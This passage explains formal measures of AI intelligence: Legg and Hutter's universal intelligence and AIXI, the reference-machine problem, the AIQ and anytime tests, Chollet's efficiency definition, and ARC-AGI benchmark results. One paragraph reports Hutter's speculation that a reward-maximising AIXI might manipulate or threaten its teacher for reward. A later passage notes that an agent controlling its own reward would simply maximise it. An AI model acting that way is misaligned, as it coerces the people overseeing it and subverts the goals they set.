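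Performance is also uneven within each ability, and a profile of ten or even fifty results cannot show this. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question well and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A user who sees a result of 90% for general knowledge therefore cannot work out from it which answers to distrust.

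Morris and colleagues expect AI's abilities to remain uneven, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might learn whatever it was bad at. Its lowest scores would then rise toward its highest, and the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum would give nearly the same grade.

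## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

The grades described so far all depend on someone's choice of tasks or abilities, and usually of weights. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid both choices. They presented their measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), while Legg was Hutter's doctoral student. The measure adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer program could describe, weighting each by a fixed rule. Hutter now also works at Google DeepMind.

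Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists and looked for common features. The definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with an environment or problem. They connect it with success, which implies a goal. They also emphasize learning and adaptation, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into an informal definition: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range ...". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this as among the definitions closest to a consensus. To get a number from this definition, Legg and Hutter had to express each part mathematically.

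### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

Earning reward can involve very different tasks, because each environment has its own rule for what earns it. The same agent might have to win at chess in one environment and find its way out of a maze in another. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that every agent understands instructions. People train dogs the same way, by giving them a treat for doing a trick. But with rewards alone, an agent has to work out what the task is as well as how to do it, and a low score doesn't show which part it failed at.

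Legg and Hutter's first example is the Two Coins Game. In each cycle, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins $1 for a correct guess. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the $1 or $0 is the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is to guess 1 every time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time, and the best guess is 2. A player who doesn't know about the bias can discover it by keeping count of the results.

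Mathematically, the agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on everything that has happened so far, and the environment is a rule that does the same for each observation and reward. The model does not restrict how the agent works inside, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose a hasty agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while a patient agent averages 0.2 over 80 cycles of exploring and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the hasty agent leads in total reward, 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the patient agent leads, 936 to 900.

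Researchers often handle this by discounting, which means multiplying each reward by a number such as 0.95 for every cycle of delay. A reward of 0.7 then counts as about 0.42 after ten cycles and about 0.004 after a hundred. But an agent that discounts at this rate has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks require more foresight than that. The measure would also depend on the rate chosen, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure.

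Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because a player could keep winning dollars forever. It would satisfy the rule if the prize were 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, because these prizes add up to 1. A player who always guessed one head with fair coins would then expect to earn 0.5 in total.

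This version of the game favors early success, but another environment might give no reward for a thousand cycles and then give all of it at once. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) observes that the set of environments in effect contains every possible preference between early and late rewards, so nobody has to choose one.

### Why simpler environments count for more

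Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, as long as the reward stays within the cap. Games of chance qualify, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight.

To set the weights, Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. A typical question asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, and the expected answer is 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. Both formulas fit the evidence, and test-takers answer 10 because 2k is simpler.

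Good reasoning of this kind can still turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by saying yes. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player would keep saying yes, unaware that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Because luck can decide the result in a single environment, they want weights that reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations.

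Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A random string of the same length almost certainly has high complexity, because it has no pattern that a much shorter program could use. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends partly on the reference machine, which is the computer or language chosen for the programs, and no program can calculate it for every environment.

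An environment with a complexity of K bits has a weight of 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one millionth. Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1.

Some critics concluded from the "no free lunch" theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. According to this theorem, no method does better than any other when results are averaged equally over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because their average uses unequal weights.

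A complex environment can be easy. For example, an environment could have intricate rules but give the agent the maximum reward whatever it does. The measure would give it a low weight because it is complex, even though every agent would succeed in it.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ in the set E. The symbols have the following meanings:

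- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score. Υ is the Greek letter upsilon.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A generalist agent earns a reward of 0.5 in each. A specialist earns 1 in the most complex environment and 0 in the other two.

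| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Generalist's weighted reward | Specialist's reward | Specialist's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.5 | 0.015625 | 1 | 0.03125 |
| **Score** | | | **0.203** | | **0.031** |

The generalist scores 6.5 times as high as the specialist, although it is not outstanding at anything. An agent that earned 1 in every environment would score 0.406, the sum of the weights.

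However, the formula doesn't always favor breadth. A specialist that earned 1 in the 2-bit environment and 0 in all others would score 0.25 and beat the generalist. Like the AGI Score, the measure is a weighted sum, so success in one environment can make up for failure in another. The weights also fall quickly as complexity rises. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's score therefore depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

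"Simple" here means describable by a short program, not easy for people. Most people can count the coffee mugs in a picture, but a program that generates realistic pictures of mugs would probably be long. A model's failures to count them might therefore have little effect on its universal intelligence.

### How simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter don't calculate a score for any real agent. They compare agents by asking which regularities each could exploit.

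An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. It still earns reward in environments that reward any action, but it can't exploit patterns. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It would earn a lot of reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else.

A very basic learning agent ranks above both. It keeps a table of which actions have brought the most reward after each observation, and it takes the best of these 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Many environments, simple and complex, have some structure that this agent could use.

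The basic agent would fail in an environment that rewards it only for doing something different from what it did last time. An agent can succeed there by alternating between two actions, but the basic agent doesn't take its previous action into account. It might even do worse than random play, because it tends to repeat whichever action has earned the best rewards, while a random agent with two actions switches half the time. An agent that also records its last two actions, observations and rewards could learn to alternate, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

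Planning ahead raises the score further. In another environment, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide, where it can rest or climb. If it climbs, it slides back down in the next cycle. In cycle k, resting gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives nothing, and sliding gives 2^(−k). An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that climbs whenever it can earns 1/3. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually rest, but one that maximizes the sum of the next two will learn to climb.

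This order agrees with common sense, which is some evidence that the formula measures something like intelligence. The evidence is limited because Legg and Hutter argue for most of the order informally, and each learning agent is an extension of the one before it. They say it is usually hard to establish which of two agents scores higher when the agents are more complex.

Legg gives a counterintuitive example in which an agent that can learn to predict only two sequences, 0000… and 1111…, scores higher than Deep Blue, because programs that describe these sequences are much shorter than a program that describes chess. He accepts this result and attributes it to the measure's strong emphasis on simple problems. He adds that such cases arise only with artificial specialists, since any person who can play chess can also learn to predict a row of zeros. He wrote in 2008 that, by this standard,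 AI research had gone backwards as researchers concentrated on increasingly specialized systems.

### AIXI

Hutter described an agent called AIXI several years before the 2007 paper, along with a way of ranking other agents by their intelligence. The measure comes from that ranking, so AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. In each cycle it does the following:

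1. It finds every program that could have produced all its observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), so shorter programs count for more.
3. It considers every possible plan for the future, including what to do after each possible observation, and calculates the plan's expected reward under the weighted mixture of programs.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan. It then discards any programs that the next observation contradicts.

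For example, suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 0.125 and 0.03125, so AIXI treats them as 80% and 20% likely. Action A would lead to a reward of 0.6 if the shorter program is right and 0 if the longer one is. Action B would lead to a reward of 0.3 in the first case and 1 in the second. The expected reward is 0.48 for A and 0.44 for B, so AIXI chooses A. If the next observation rules out the shorter program, AIXI will choose B instead.

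The shortest program that fits the evidence doesn't always determine AIXI's choice. If there were five different 5-bit programs under which B gives a reward of 1 and A gives no reward, their combined weight would be 0.156, more than the 3-bit program's 0.125, and AIXI would choose B from the start.

AIXI also needs no separate rule for when to explore, because it maximizes expected reward over the whole future. As *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains, an unfamiliar action is worth trying if what AIXI learns from it is likely to bring more reward later. AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

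AIXI is optimal only on a weighted average over all environments, so other agents can do better in particular ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads, whereas Google's driving system has a good deal. Google's system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likewise expects that a robot controlled by AIXI would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery.

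No computer could run AIXI exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. AIXI's score is still useful as a theoretical upper limit, which Legg notes applies to all future machines, however powerful.

The measure adds up reward regardless of how the agent obtained it, unless the environment penalizes the method, so a high score would not mean that an agent is safe. Hutter raises the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, and he leaves open whether an agent that only maximizes reward would be friendly or behave like a psychopath.

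### What the measure counts and leaves out

Universal intelligence accounts for breadth, success and learning. Learning affects the score because an agent begins each environment without knowing which one it is in, and the reward it misses while finding out lowers its total reward.

This makes the measure hard to apply to a trained language model. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method, judged by everything they achieve over a lifetime of learning. Anyone comparing a finished model with AIXI should first give AIXI the same training data. The levels framework and the ability batteries, by contrast, grade finished systems.

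Legg and Hutter deliberately leave how much computation an agent uses out of their measure. Several earlier definitions of intelligence require an agent to make good use of limited time or resources. Legg and Hutter respond that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider its smaller brain a reason to call it more intelligent. They regard efficiency as an important goal for AI research but not as part of intelligence.

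The measure ignores computation time, which makes it less relevant to real systems. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an environment with a short description can still take extensive computation to predict. For example, a short program can reward an agent for naming the next digit of pi, starting from the trillionth. In Legg and Hutter's model, the environment waits for the agent's answer, so an agent that takes a year scores the same as one that takes a second. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies how much intelligence a system gets from its energy, replaces the infinite sum with a weighted list of tasks. This makes the measure easier to calculate, but someone again has to choose the tasks.

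The measure also has no human reference point. An IQ score shows how a person compares with other people, but Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute score. They thought a relative scale would not suit machines, because some might perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the average would keep changing as technology improved.

As a result, nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about more complex ones, since much of the brain specializes in processing information from the human senses. They suggest that some machine learning algorithms might score nearly as high as people, or even higher.

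No point on the scale marks AGI. Hutter considers this an advantage, because intelligence comes in degrees and any line between intelligent and unintelligent agents would be arbitrary. But *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter wrote with others, borrows the Competent level from Morris and colleagues to define AGI. It uses universal intelligence only to support the idea of a continuum, with AGI at some point along it, superintelligence well above that and AIXI at the upper end.

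### Replies to objections

Some critics found it unrealistic that environments give out rewards, and that these can never exceed a fixed total. The physical universe doesn't define rewards for particular agents. Legg and Hutter agree, and say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. They include this system in the environment to keep the mathematics simple. They don't put it under the agent's control, because the agent's best strategy would then be to give itself the maximum reward all the time, much as a person might take drugs.

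A related objection is that an agent which can't choose its own goals isn't really intelligent. Legg questions whether people choose theirs. Someone who decides to become a scientist or a rock star may be acting on a deeper biological drive for status. He acknowledges that such explanations are controversial and doesn't defend them. His stronger point is that people building a machine will probably want to decide its main objective themselves. That is a reason to build machines that don't choose their own goals, but it doesn't show that choosing goals has nothing to do with intelligence.

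Other critics say the measure ignores consciousness, understanding and creativity. Legg and Hutter reply that these matter only if they affect how well an agent performs in some environment, in which case the score already reflects them. They apply the same reasoning to a machine that looks up its answers in an enormous table, so Maudlin's objection to judging intelligence by behavior applies to their measure as much as to the levels framework.

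An agent can also be intelligent without achieving anything. Legg's examples include a person thinking quietly in a dark room and a child who rushes through an IQ test to go outside and play. He answers that calling an agent intelligent means it would perform well in some reasonable test, such as one that offers the child a bribe. Testers therefore have to specify how they conducted a test, and a low score may reflect a poor setup.

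The remaining objection is that intelligence is a human concept, so a measure with no reference to people must be about something else. Legg compares this to an argument by the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who had doubted that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Once airplanes existed, Newcomb denied that they were "flying", because birds did something quite different. Everyone else extended the meaning of the word, and Legg expects the same to happen with "intelligence" as AI improves. He also argues that a technical definition need not match everyday usage. Physicists, for example, don't need to change their definition of energy because people say they feel "full of energy".

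These replies justify a concept of intelligence that isn't limited to humans, but they don't show that the score is useful to people. Most computable environments are unrelated to anything people care about, and an agent could do well in the simplest ones without being able to run a business or care for a patient. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set too broad could restrict it to tasks of current or future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. Strictly restricting the set would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. It would also require someone to decide which tasks interest people, the kind of choice Legg and Hutter designed their measure to avoid.

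## From the formal measure to practical tests

Legg and Hutter's formula does not require anyone to choose the tasks, but no computer can calculate an agent's exact score, and the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Researchers who wanted a usable test had to simplify the formula, which brought back some of the choices that Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid.

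### Why no computer can calculate the score

The weight of an environment depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it. If someone writes a 500-bit program for a maze, the maze's complexity is at most 500 bits. To show that it is exactly 500, they would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running and may never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will finish, a question known as the halting problem.

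No program can calculate the complexity of every string. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, but by definition no program that short can print that string, which is a contradiction.

The formula also sums over infinitely many environments, each of which may go on forever, and a tester has no way to check that a given program will keep its total reward below the cap. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". More computing time can bring an estimate closer to the true score, but nobody can tell how close it is.

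### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language. Lisp is designed for handling lists, so environments with a list-like structure have short descriptions in it. Prolog is designed for logical rules, so it has short descriptions for environments that follow them. Legg and Veness point out that developers seeking a higher score on a Lisp-like machine would do best to work on list-like problems.

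The choice of language can reverse the ranking of two agents even when neither agent changes. In the earlier example with environments of 2, 3 and 5 bits, the generalist earned 0.5 in each and scored 0.203. The specialist earned 1 in the 5-bit environment and nothing in the others, and scored 0.031. Suppose that in another language the 5-bit environment takes 2 bits to describe and the 2-bit environment takes 5. The generalist still scores 0.203 because it earns the same in every environment, but the specialist now scores 0.25.

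The choice of universal machine can greatly change the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a translator, so switching machines changes a complexity by at most the translator's length. A 100-bit translator is negligible for many purposes, such as measuring the complexity of a billion-bit string. But Legg and Hutter's weights halve with each additional bit of complexity, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰, and environments with short programs have most of the total weight.

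In an extreme case, a one-bit program on the chosen machine could describe an environment with two levers. The agent earns rewards that add up to 1 as long as it keeps pressing the left lever, and it earns nothing more once it presses the right one. This environment has a weight of 0.5, so an agent that always presses left scores at least 0.5 overall. An agent that presses right first earns nothing here, and because all the weights add up to at most 1, its overall score is at most 0.5, however well it does in other environments.

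Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved general results of this kind. On some reference machines, AIXI stops exploring and follows an arbitrary plan because it expects to lose all future reward if it deviates. An AIXI built for one machine can therefore score close to the minimum when tested with another. A very simple agent can score close to the maximum on a machine chosen to suit it. They concluded that both the agent and the measure depend on the choice of machine.

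Leike and Hutter showed that one way of ranking agents without weights also fails. Under this rule, one agent is better than another only if it earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. If all computable environments count, no agent is better than any other by this rule, because wherever two agents act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another environment does the opposite.

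Several fixes are possible, but none identifies a single correct machine. Legg and Veness say that very powerful agents such as AIXI will do well on any machine if they can train on sample environments before the test, though this does not help with more limited agents. A tester could also choose a very simple machine, which would emphasize small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. Or the machine could resemble the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Scores would then be more relevant to people, but such a machine is much harder to build, and someone would have to decide what goes into it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* replaces the weighted sum with an election in which environments vote on which of two agents is better. Different voting rules give different comparisons, so someone has to choose the rule instead of the machine.

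### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

Even if researchers agreed on a machine, they would still have to explain why simple environments should count for more. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. People differ enormously in what they call simple, and Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation, under any definition, for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. Simplicity and complexity exist side by side, since particles combine into planets and individuals into nations.

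They also ask why anyone should settle on a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence. Their main example is missing data. In a large US survey, more than 40% of income reports are missing. Suppose 60% of people answer, and half of those earn over $50,000. A simple assumption is that the people who don't answer are similar, which gives an estimate of 50%. But the data alone show only that the share is between 30%, if none of them earn that much, and 70%, if all of them do. More answers at the same response rate would not narrow this range. An agent that always makes the simple assumption may be confident without good reason.

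The first of two good replies comes from the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, and Dominitz and Manski describe it themselves. Sterkenburg uses statistical learning theory to defend simplicity as a means of learning reliably, without assuming that the truth is simple. For example, there are only 1,024 programs of exactly 10 bits. If a wrong program has an even chance of matching each of 20 yes-or-no observations, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching them all, so a 10-bit program that fits is unlikely to do so by luck. But there are about a billion 30-bit programs, and around a thousand of them would fit by luck alone. Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity can matter for practical reasons like these, but they don't accept that the reasons extend to decisions in general.

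The other reply is mathematical and bears more directly on the weights. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given limit. If the weights of all environments add up to a finite total, the total weight above the limit must shrink toward zero as the limit rises. Any such measure must therefore give almost no weight to sufficiently complex environments, whatever the world is like. But the weights don't have to halve with each added bit of complexity. Most of the weight could go to environments of around a million bits, which might describe human life better.

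Legg and Hutter can also treat the weights as a scoring rule instead of a claim about the world, since human intelligence tests already reward people for finding the simplest pattern. That is a reasonable basis for a test of inference, but it doesn't answer Dominitz and Manski's objection if the score is meant to predict how well an agent will do in the environments people face.

### Random programs as environments

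Legg and Veness turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They replaced the infinite sum with a random sample. A tester generates a program by choosing bits at random until the program is complete, lets the agent interact with it, and records the reward. After many programs, the tester averages the rewards. The tester doesn't need to calculate complexities or apply weights, because each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated.

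Their reference machine was BF, a language with only eight commands, such as "move right", "add one" and "start loop". They added a command that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward and an observation. For example, a program with two commands could read the agent's latest action, a number from 0 to 4, and write it as the reward. An agent would do best in that environment by always choosing 4.

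The halting problem is less serious in practice than in theory, since a program that never stops is no more useful than one that takes too long. Legg and Veness allowed each program 1,000 steps per cycle and discarded those that exceeded this limit. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100 and did not lose value with time, and each trial had a fixed length.

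They tested six kinds of agent. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the order from lowest to highest was:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-term value of each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions that led to a reward |
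| HLQ(λ) | Does the same, and adjusts how fast it learns |
| MC-AIXI | Builds a limited model of the environment and plans ahead by simulating possible futures |

This is the order that Legg and Veness expected. It held when they changed the number of symbols, swapped the order of rewards and observations, or gave programs more time to run. When they let MC-AIXI simulate more futures before each action, its score rose. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and no longer ranked first in shorter trials, and attempts to fix this failed. Trial length is therefore another choice that can change the ranking.

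The results show that a test based on the formula can work, at least for agents whose ranking is fairly obvious in advance. They don't settle the reference machine problem, because Legg and Veness tried only one machine, BF. It's also unclear how much the environments have to do with human concerns. Nearly 40% of the programs had ten commands or fewer, and the shortest produced nothing interesting. Once programs reached about 30 commands, the researchers themselves couldn't understand many of the environments.

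### The anytime test

A year earlier, the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed a test for any subject, from an animal to a robot or an extraterrestrial. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test lasts. The test starts with simple environments and short time limits, then gets harder or easier depending on how well the subject does, so slow and fast subjects can take the same test.

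Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also changed how the test measures complexity. They added the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps counts as 30 bits. An examiner can calculate this version because programs that run too long exceed any given limit and are excluded from the search. It also addresses the complaint that universal intelligence ignores computation time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe left out environments in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows. They also balanced the rewards so that random behavior earns zero, and Legg and Veness adopted this idea.

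In 2011 Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues gave a related test to both people and a program. Its environments had only three, six or nine states, and a reward and a punishment moved among them along a fixed path. According to Legg and Veness, the people did no better than simple Q-learning, a method from 1989. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns in these environments suited algorithms better than people. If so, the test avoided a bias toward humans but left out most of what makes people more capable than Q-learning.

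All the programs tested in these experiments predate modern language models. Running AIQ on a language model today would be possible but expensive. A test with 10,000 random programs, each run for 100,000 cycles, requires a billion decisions, which would cost $100,000 even at a hundredth of a cent per decision. The model would also need notes or other memory for such long trials. Hernández-Orallo's later work on language models includes the demand scales of Zhou and colleagues, which rate existing questions and don't use random programs.

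### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different formal definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him as saying that intelligence is "a process" and skill is "the output of that process".

Chollet thinks measures of achieved skill mislead because developers can give a system skill without improving its ability to handle something unfamiliar. They can build the solution into the system, as they did with much of Deep Blue's chess ability, or train it on so many examples that little in the test is new. The system's score then reflects the developers' knowledge or the amount of training. Universal intelligence has the same weakness, since an agent with stored solutions to the thousand simplest environments would score very well without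 having to learn them.

Leaving out some weights, Chollet's formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the task a system's training did not prepare it for. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a card game, with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both start with 100 units of relevant information, but one learns from 400 more units and the other from 4,900. Dividing difficulty by total information gives 0.5/500 = 0.001 for the first system and 0.5/5,000 = 0.0001 for the second, so the first is ten times as efficient.

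Chollet defines these quantities with the same theory of program length that Legg and Hutter use, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly either. As a practical test, he designed puzzles that need only very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object, and that give everyone the same few examples. Differences in score should then mostly reflect differences in efficiency.

Another objection is that intelligence may involve more than efficiency. A surgeon's patients, for example, care more about skill than about how quickly the surgeon learned it. *On a measure of intelligence* raises this objection, but accepts that learning efficiently is one way intelligence shows itself.

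### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's puzzles became the first of three ARC-AGI benchmarks. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grids contain green outlines on a black background. In the second grids, the cells enclosed by green have turned yellow, while those inside outlines with a gap have stayed black. Most people see the rule quickly, even if they have never seen the puzzle before.

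ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that at each step an agent receives only a 64-by-64 grid of colors and a list of permitted actions. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover which shapes are guards, how they move and what counts as winning.

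The best AI scores come from ARC Prize's results up to November 20, 2026.

| Version | Human result | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% for two testers; an average of 64% for online workers on the public evaluation puzzles | 98.5%, shared by several models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved every puzzle | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can complete every game | 100%, GPT-6.2 |

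*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, notes that the two testers who scored 97% and 98% were probably not typical people. The online workers in LeGris and Vong's study averaged only 64%, yet for 99% of the puzzles at least one of the ten workers assigned found the solution. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without training, but not that an average person would score 100%.

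ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring learning efficiency because it counts actions. A system gets full marks only if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline. The baseline was originally the second-best person's count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this was so strict that one unlucky early choice could spoil a player's score. The baseline is now the median among people who completed the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. This is a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried, because it excludes people who gave up.

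ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra nevertheless used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than this baseline. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people. Astra kept notes in its own compact notation on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned next.

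### Cost and setup

A system that is efficient in actions can still be expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. The test set has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so this is about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, or roughly $18 for a completed game. Astra cost about 19 times as much. However, most of a tester's fee pays for time. The energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

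More reasoning effort sometimes lowered the cost. With the standard software, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, which cost $38,166, and 62.7% at maximum effort, which cost $26,098.

Costs vary at least as much among AI systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that ARC systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 24% at about $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. A version for ARC-AGI-3 scored 75.56%. It tried short series of moves, then saved to files the rules it had confirmed and the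 guesses it had ruled out.

Changing the software around a model can also reverse a ranking, much as changing the reference machine can. On ARC Prize's list of best results, GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2, 100% to 97.7%. But Faisal reports that with the standard software, which is the same for every model, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra, 81.2% to 70.3%.

Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%, although they reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. Under Chollet's definition, instructions to model a game as a program count as priors because people supplied that knowledge, but ARC-AGI-3 does not subtract priors when scoring.

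The benchmark also does not count what a model learned before the test. People start a game with a lifetime of experience, while a language model has already trained on a large part of the internet and possibly practiced on similar games. Developers and others had submitted nearly a million results on the public games by the time ARC Prize revised its baseline. The private games are new to the model but follow a familiar style. Counting actions therefore measures only the experience a system needs within a game, which is one part of the denominator in Chollet's formula.

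*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the broader worry that the tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize partly agrees. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, whereas the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

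### What survives of the formal approach

The exact formula cannot serve as a yardstick, mainly because its scores depend on the choice of reference machine. Nobody can compute the formula either, but sampling gets around that problem. Even a more accurate estimate of the score would still depend on the chosen machine. AIXI remains valuable as a theoretical ideal, but only for a given machine.

Legg and Hutter's way of testing has lasted better. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment and lets it learn by acting what brings success, as they proposed. But people designed its games by hand and set its standard by human performance, so it lacks the universal range of environments and the independence from humans that Legg and Hutter wanted. In return, people can understand the tasks and compare the scores with their own.

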